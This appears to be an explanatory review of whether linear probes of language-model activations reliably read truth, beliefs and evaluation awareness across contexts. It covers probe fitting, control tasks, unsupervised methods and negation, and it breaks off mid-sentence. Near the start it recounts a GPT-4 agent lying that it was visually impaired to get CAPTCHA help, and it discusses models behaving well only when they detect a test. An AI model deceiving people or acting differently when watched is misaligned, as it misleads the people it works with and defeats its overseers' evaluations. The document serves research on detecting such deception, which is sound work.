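# Do probe readings of concepts and beliefs in language models hold across contexts?

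## What does it mean to read a concept or belief from a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. In the process, it computes many long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property from those activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt comes from a test. The score a probe gives to one activation is a reading, which researchers take as evidence about a concept the model represents or something it apparently believes.

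Researchers read a model's activations mainly because what it says is not always reliable evidence of what it represents. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) starts from cases in which a model outputs a falsehood although it apparently has the information to reject it. In one case, reported by OpenAI, an agent built on GPT-4 sought a person's help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision. It had written in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot, but a model could lie without leaving such notes. Evaluation awareness raises a similar worry. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) defines it as the ability to tell test prompts from ordinary use and potentially to adjust behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test, good test results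 are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and asking the model whether it takes the prompt for a test would again rely on what it says.

Neuroscientists used classifiers to read information from brain activity before researchers did the same with language models. In the textbook case, described in *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017), volunteers look at striped patterns of two orientations while a scanner records activity in the visual cortex. A linear classifier learns from some of the recordings to tell the orientations apart, then labels the rest. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) calls the linear probe essentially equivalent to this technique, though with far better data, because one point of a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while every number inside a language model can be inspected. *Probing Classifiers*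 (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach in language processing to 2015, when researchers began predicting grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers at every layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, which measure it without altering it. The comparison leaves out that researchers must calibrate each language-model probe on texts they choose, and that the calibration may not suit other texts.

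### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

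Each layer of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before it. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps as additions. Leaving out some rescaling, for a token with vector x:

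x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Both steps add their output to a running sum, called the residual stream, without overwriting what was there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the original embedding plus the output of all previous layers. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may pick up something the model computed at layer 8.

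For most probes, an activation is the value of this sum at one layer for one token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a 20-token sentence produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole input.

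The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary from the last token's final activation, and then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between the logits of two possible answers, such as YES and NO, is the output margin. Apart from some rescaling, the logits are a linear function of the final activation, so the output margin is the projection of that activation onto a direction. A linear probe also projects an activation onto a direction, but the activation usually comes from an earlier layer and the researcher fits the direction.

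Probes read directions rather than single numbers because individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behaviour. The idea that one direction might correspond to one concept is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are linear, from a strong form, in which all are. The weak form is enough for a truth probe if truth is one of the linear features.

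### Fitting a probe

The first step is to collect labelled texts. Marks and Tegmark fill in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They define truth as factual correctness and use only claims simple enough that the model very likely has the right answer. For evaluation awareness, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair poses the same basic task once as a user's request and once as a test, and the two prompts match in style, length and topic. They need to match because a classifier will use any difference that helps it separate the two groups, even one unrelated to the concept.

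Researchers next choose which token and layer to read from. Marks and Tegmark use the punctuation mark at the end of the statement, by which point the model has processed the whole claim. The activation at the last word may vary more with the word itself ("China", say) than with whether the claim is true. Many researchers try every layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes fitting a probe at each of 80 layers for each of six datasets and keeping the best one per dataset. The best of 80 probes will look good partly by luck, so it needs a further test on data that wasn't used to choose it.

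Then the researcher fits a direction. Write x for an activation and y for its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. Logistic regression computes

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·x multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and b that minimise

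−Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

a sum over all the labelled texts that punishes confident mistakes most. Alain and Bengio used the version for many classes and noted that the problem is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

Difference of means needs no such search. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements, μ⁻, from the average activation of the true ones, μ⁺:

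θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with reading θ·x

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two true statements give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2), and two false ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The direction θ is the difference between these averages, (3, 0). A new activation (2, 5) gets the reading 3×2 + 0×5 = 6. The point halfway between the two averages scores 7.5, so a probe with its threshold there classifies the new statement as false. The second number doesn't affect the reading because its average is the same for both groups, even though it varies within each.

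Logistic regression and difference of means can sort the same texts equally well and still find different directions. Marks and Tegmark imagine a second feature, unrelated to truth in the training texts, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from this feature, which helps with sorting but moves w off the truth direction. Difference of means stays on the truth direction, provided that the second feature is equally common among true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version, θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the two groups. They reserve it for new data from the same distribution as the training data, presumably because the correction fits the way features vary together in one set of texts, which may differ in another.

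There are other ways to fit a probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) includes support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin, and small neural networks, whose boundary can be curved. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe a method that puts each text into a template that asks how much of a concept the text contains, then finds the main axis along which the activations of contrasting texts differ.

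To score new text, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) projects a prompt's activations onto the probe's direction, averages the results into one score and sets a threshold. Researchers fit a frozen probe once and then apply it unchanged to new text or models.

### Measuring how well a reading sorts

The usual measure of how well a probe separates two groups is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 4, 2 and 1, and two false ones score 3 and 0. The 4 is above both false scores, and the 2 and the 1 are each above only the 0. Four of the six true-false pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates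 the groups well but backwards, which can happen when a direction that correlated with truth in the training texts correlates with falsehood in the new ones.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to every score in the example leaves AUROC at 0.67, but a threshold of 2.5 set beforehand would now class all five statements as true. If a new context shifts all the readings together, a probe can therefore keep a perfect AUROC even though the old threshold no longer separates true statements from false ones.

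### Decodable, used, about

People who say that a model "represents" truth may mean that information about truth can be decoded from its activations, that the model uses this information, or that one of its internal states is about truth rather than something that merely accompanies it. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find such differences in meaning across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science.

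Decodability is the easiest of these to show. An activation R carries information about a feature z if knowing R reduces uncertainty about z, that is, if I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z|R) is greater than zero, where H is the average surprise at learning the value of z. But no layer can contain more information about the input than the input did. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file as raw code, which has at least as much information but doesn't help a person recognise the lion in time to run. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", in which a strong enough classifier could identify objects from retinal signals even though the retina itself doesn't recognise objects. Similarly, a large enough probe could learn geography and judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada" from the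 tokens alone. A linear probe can compute less on its own, but it only roughly approximates what the model can extract, since most of the processing from one layer to the next is nonlinear.

Whether the model uses the information is a causal question. Researchers train the probe after the model has been trained, on a task they choose, and Belinkov stresses that nothing in this procedure connects the probe's output to the model's. Baker and colleagues allow that a state can be relevant to a task and easy to decode yet have no causal effect. In brain research, Ritchie and colleagues coined the name "decoder's dictum" for the inference that information is represented because it can be decoded. They reject this inference, largely because researchers seldom know which information the classifier uses. More direct tests intervene on the model while it runs, either by steering (adding a direction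 to its activations) or by erasure (removing the information along a direction).

A state can carry information and affect the output without being about the thing named in the probe's label. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing factory, but it represents only the streets, because its owner uses it to get around and not for anything to do with ink. Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The state that a truth probe reads might instead be about how closely "Beijing" and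 "China" are associated, how likely the sentence is to occur, or what most people would say.

Reading a belief is harder than reading a concept because beliefs can be false. Baker and colleagues note that information alone leaves no room for misrepresentation, because a state that correlates with both faces and face-like objects carries information about both. Truth datasets label statements by whether they are true. If a model wrongly treats Chicago as being in Canada, a good belief probe should give that statement a high reading, but the scoring will count this as the probe's error. Marks and Tegmark use only very simple claims, which keeps the model's apparent beliefs in line with the truth. On harder material the two diverge, and a lower AUROC may then reflect the model's mistakes as well as the probe's.

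### What a reading might have to survive

Transfer is how well a probe performs on data of a different kind from its training data. A probe that handles one kind of difference may fail on another. The examples below assume a truth probe trained on short statements about cities.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | The same template with cities that were not in the training set |
| Topic | Statements about the meanings of Spanish words |
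| Wording | The same claims with "not" in them, or as questions, or inside a casual message |
| Difficulty | Claims that take several steps of reasoning to check |
| Place in the conversation | The same claim ten turns later, after the user has disputed it |
| Motive | Instructions that give the model a reason to assert what is false |
| The model | The same probe, frozen, on a version of the model that has had further training |

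A frozen probe may fail after one of these changes for several reasons. Its readings may still rank examples well but need a new threshold, which AUROC would show. The information may lie along another direction, which a probe retrained on the new data would find. Or no linear probe may find the information. Only this last case suggests that the model has stopped encoding the concept linearly, and even then a nonlinear probe might recover it.

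A probe can hold across contexts even if its score changes. If a user talks a model out of a correct claim by the tenth turn, a belief probe's score should change, but a truth probe's should not. If the model instead changes its answer because it has a motive to lie, the belief probe's score should stay the same.

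## How can one tell that a probe reads the concept and not something correlated with it?

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may read a correlated feature, called a confound, instead of truth. For example, people make true statements more often than false ones, so the probe may read how common a claim is.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if people commonly make the claim and −2 if they rarely do. In the training data, every true claim is common and every false one is rare, so the true claims give (1, 2) and the false ones give (−1, −2). The difference of means is then (2, 4), and the threshold halfway between the groups is 0.

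| Statement | Activation | Reading | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and common (in training) | (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 | true |
| False and rare (in training) | (−1, −2) | −2 − 8 = −10 | false |
| True but rare | (1, −2) | 2 − 8 = −6 | false |
| False but common | (−1, 2) | −2 + 8 = 6 | true |

The probe gets an AUROC of 1 on the kinds of statement it was trained on and 0 on the other two. A different fitting method wouldn't reliably help, because the direction (1, 0), which reads only truth, and the direction (0, 1), which reads only commonness, both separate the training data perfectly. The labels give no reason to prefer the first. The probe gives commonness twice the weight of truth because the groups are further apart on commonness.

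Training on all four kinds of statement in equal numbers solves the problem. The averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier truth and deception probes, likewise finds that the make-up of the training data affects how well a probe separates its concept from spurious ones. But researchers can only balance their data for confounds they have thought of, so they rely on more general controls for the rest.

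### New items and new topics

The most basic control is to test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on. Each activation has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred statements, even a random one, and its score on the training set means little. If a probe trained on statements about some cities also sorts statements about others, it has done more than memorise the answers. But the new statements come from the same template and source, so they have the same confound, and the probe in the example would pass this test.

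A new topic is a harder test for a probe. A probe trained on "The city of [city] is in [country]" might read how strongly the two names are associated, which wouldn't help it judge statements about the meanings of Spanish words. If it succeeds on those too, it isn't relying on a feature specific to geography. It could still be reading a feature that correlates with truth in every topic. How common a statement is is probably one such feature, since people give correct translations more often than wrong ones. Distinguishing truth from commonness requires statements that are common but false, such as popular misconceptions, or true but rare, such as "Chicago is not in Canada".

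### Random labels

To measure how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a meaningless task alongside the real one. The real task was to label every word in a sentence with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then define

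selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could do almost as well with meaningless labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't help.

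Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, and can often guess the part of speech from the word.

The random labels need to follow some pattern that a probe could exploit. If every statement in a truth dataset got its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new statements, and selectivity would look high whatever the probe was reading. Giving each city one random label would instead show how well the probe can do just by recognising cities. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to position. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning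 will work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could do better than chance by reading position alone. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they read more than position.

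Others have objected that control tasks don't isolate the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same random tag in the control task, which rewards memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. Its 74.5% score on the control task made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control-task scores also depend on how easily the activations reveal each word, so the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity.

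High selectivity has a more serious limit for truth probes, because it shows only that the activations encode something that lines up with the real labels. The probe in the worked example would score perfectly on the real labels and could do badly on random ones, which would make it highly selective for the wrong feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

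### How hard the labels are to learn

Hewitt and Liang had to try many probe sizes by hand to find selective ones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Their measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations.

In the version that is easier to implement, the sender transmits a first block of labels at full price. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

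L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y|x)

where the sum runs over all later labels and p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before. For 100 true-or-false labels, guessing costs 100 bits. If the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 after the first ten, the other 90 cost about 0.15 bits each and the total drops to about 24. A probe that needs many examples, or a complicated rule, saves less.

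Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. Their second method of measuring code length, which counts the probe's weights directly, gave 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but they still needed the longer code. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code was never shorter.

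A short code shows that the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, but that pattern may be commonness rather than truth. In the worked example, commonness separates the groups twice as widely as truth does, so a probe can predict the labels from commonness with smaller weights, and a preference for simple probes, if anything, favours the confound.

### Baselines that see only the text

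A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but without the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with four such baselines, which use single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. If one of them matches the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model computed anything beyond what is obvious from the wording.

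Probes often pass this test. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probe did significantly better on the evaluation datasets than a classifier based on word statistics. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested harder cases, using 220 requests whose wording is misleading about the capabilities they require. Its probes identified the required capability 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings.

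A probe that outperforms a text baseline may still be reading something other than the concept. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. It beat a word-count baseline by 0.11 in AUROC, but it beat a baseline fitted to the model's own output uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. A probe trained to predict correctness did about as well (0.766 against 0.760), so the original probe may be reading difficulty. The word-count baseline couldn't have revealed this, because the prompt doesn't state how difficult a problem is for the model, or how common or plausible a claim seems to it. Training a second probe on the suspected confound, as this study did with correctness, is a more direct check.

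### Looking for truth without labels

None of these controls tests whether the labels are correct. The labels come from people, so on questions that people get wrong or can't answer, a probe trained on them may learn what people believe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that doesn't use labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

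CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

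consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is lowest when the two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would meet this condition, so the confidence loss penalizes such outputs. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case. The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

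Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the probe could stay accurate even when the model's answers became less accurate.

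The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy its losses. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore reaches the best possible loss, although its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

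Their second theorem shows that for any CCS probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same total loss, provided the confidence loss treats 0 and 1 alike. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the new probe outputs 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ instead of p⁺ and p⁻. The theorems don't show that training would find such probes or that a linear probe could express them. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it.

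Farquhar and colleagues first had Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to chance, and many CCS probes instead predicted the added word perfectly. When they inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted that opinion, though they acknowledge that the methods may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer in the prompt. In a subtler test, examples showed Alice misclassifying any text about a company because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although these probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The methods were less affected on a model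 tuned to follow instructions, but they still predicted Alice's opinion when the prompt repeated it often enough.

Probes trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer. The unsupervised methods found a more prominent feature instead.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps to explain why. On statements about cities, CCS reached 99% accuracy in Llama 2, 98% without the consistency loss, and only 70% without the confidence loss. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which activations vary most, so much of CCS's success comes from truth being prominent in tidy datasets, and less from the logic of negation. Schouten and Bloem replace the two losses with a formula for finding a direction along which the two members of a pair are opposite, relative to how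 much activations vary along it. This removes the dependence on random starting weights, but the formula can't identify which feature is truth when several differ between the members of a pair.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distractors by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Later tests suggest that the problem remains unsolved. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and altered one of the two at random by adding a character's approval, adding punctuation or changing the tense. The most prominent additions lowered accuracy. On politicians' statements, most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.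 No method was reliable, including a probe trained with labels on an easier task, and combining methods helped only partly.

### Testing consistency under negation

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, reply to such failures with a further check. They train CCS probes in the ordinary way, then test whether the readings stay coherent when a statement turns into its opposite. Their pairs consist of a harmful claim and a safe one, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". Each claim appears once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", which gives four readings. Write a⁺ and a⁻ for the safe claim and b⁺ and b⁻ for the harmful one. The first measure is

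contradiction index = a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻

It is high if the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. Readings of a⁺ = 0.92, a⁻ = 0.08, b⁺ = 0.14 and b⁻ = 0.86 give about 0.20. The second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one claim with rejecting the other:

polar consistency = ½[(a⁺ − b⁻)² + (a⁻ − b⁺)²]

It is negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions differ on which claim is more credible. Ideally, both measures are close to zero.

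Sadiekh and colleagues applied the test to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset had 622 pairs, some made by negation and some by rephrasing, and another had 625 made by negation alone. A control version replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the way the pairs were made changed polar consistency by only 0.030 on average and the contradiction index by 0.073. Replacing "not" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. The word "not" was about equally common in harmful and safe claims, so its presence alone can't explain the result. The readings seem to depend on how "not" changes the claim's meaning.

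The measures would catch some of the distractors that CCS picked up. Suppose a probe reads a feature with value h, either 0 or 1, as in Farquhar and colleagues' proof. If the feature is the same for both claims, like "Banana" at the end of the prompt, the contradiction index is h² + (1 − h)² = 1, which indicates incoherence. If the feature reverses when the claim does, both measures are 0. Truth reverses with the claim, but so does agreement with Alice or with what most people think. The test therefore can't distinguish a model's own view from one it attributes to somebody else. The pairs were also not labelled by truth, so a coherent reading might track how offensive a claim is.

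The effect was also weaker than the control suggests. Only 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models' layers separated harmful from safe claims with at least 75% accuracy. Among the larger models, the median contradiction index associated with that accuracy was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that a probe would get by answering 0.5 to everything. The extended version of the paper (2025) adds that in one model, DeBERTa Large, harmful and safe claims formed much the same pattern even after "ttt" replaced "not". It attributes this to the model's architecture, but the probe may not have depended on the negation in that model.

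### What a probe that passes has shown

Suppose a truth probe passes all the controls and still works on data where a statement's commonness doesn't predict its truth. One can then say that, for texts like those tested, the activations at this layer contain linearly readable information that separates true statements from false ones, and that memorised items, topic, wording and commonness don't explain the separation. A high AUROC alone doesn't show this. The information may still not be about truth, because a feature that nobody varied separately from truth, such as what experts would say, could produce the same results.

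A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into many smaller features. It ranked them first by their share in the direction, then by their estimated influence on whether the model answered "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Chance would have produced fewer than one, so the probe and the answer are related, but the other 88 of the probe's top features were not among the 100 with the most estimated influence on the answer.

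## Does a truth reading carry over to new topics, negations and kinds of truth?

A truth probe trained on simple statements usually works on statements about other topics. It works on negated statements only if its training data included enough of them. It often fails to predict which of a model's own answers are wrong, or to detect when the model defers to a mistaken user. Some researchers conclude from these failures that a model has separate notions of truth for different tasks. Others think that a shared notion exists and that probes trained on narrow data miss it.

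### From new topics to the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, looked for a notion of truth that doesn't depend on topic. They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. They trained their probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

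Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for its Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. The Llama probe correctly classified 92% of statements about cities but only 69% of those about elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the models had seen more text about cities.

The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. At layer 28 it got 64% right with the usual threshold of 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88, and the probe got 71% of the rest right. So part of the drop came from an upward shift in all the readings.

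Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similar results on new topics. Then they negated some of the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy at three of the model's 60 layers.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
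|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, no negated statements in training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, negated company statements in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies, no negated statements in training | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, negated facts in training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

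An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, as if the probe were classifying each sentence without the "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not after a mild change. Adding negated statements on another topic to the training data helped only a little, even though that data now also included the original versions of the test statements.

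### Curated statements and larger models

Marks and Tegmark studied the problem with simpler data. They used statements about cities and Spanish words, as well as comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and made opposites by adding "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They fitted probes in three sizes of Llama 2 and tested them on all the other datasets, including pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or" and more varied claims from earlier studies.

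Marks and Tegmark found that, in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with every fitting method they used. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, and probes transferred better in the larger models than in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Differences in the activations may explain why size mattered. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same. The directions for city statements and their negations also changed across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, from opposite in early layers to right angles and finally to aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models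 and earlier layers represent something like close association ("Paris" goes with "France"), and that larger models and later layers also represent something closer to truth.

They also tested whether the probes only read how probable a text is. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for city statements but −0.63 for negated ones, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets with a negative correlation. Probability alone therefore can't explain a probe that separates true from false statements in both the city and negated city datasets.

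Finally, Marks and Tegmark added the probes' directions to the model's activations to see whether it would treat false statements as true. Each prompt contained two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for the model to label. They scaled the direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, and measured

effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

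where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. The table gives results for directions fitted on city statements and their negations, with the opposite intervention (subtracting the direction from true statements) in the last column.

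| Model | Method | False made true | True made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | Logistic regression | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.95 |

So a direction learned from cities changed how the model labelled Spanish words. Logistic regression was much less effective in the smaller model, although its probes sorted the Spanish statements about as well. The difference of means between likely and unlikely text is a poor truth probe, but it also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, which Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain. Probability and truth correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish statements, so the test may not separate the two well.

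### Two directions instead of one

These experiments left open whether a model has one truth direction or a different one for each type of statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions account for both the transfer and the failures. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and form. The label τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which has the same effect in affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, whose effect reverses in negated statements.

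The product τp is the truth value that the statement would have without the "not". "The city of Paris is not in France" is false (τ = −1) and negated (p = −1), so τp = 1, the same as for "The city of Paris is in France". The t_P direction could therefore be what Marks and Tegmark called close association.

Now suppose that a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe only on affirmative statements. With p = 1, true statements average μ + t_G + t_P and false ones average μ − t_G − t_P, so the probe's direction is

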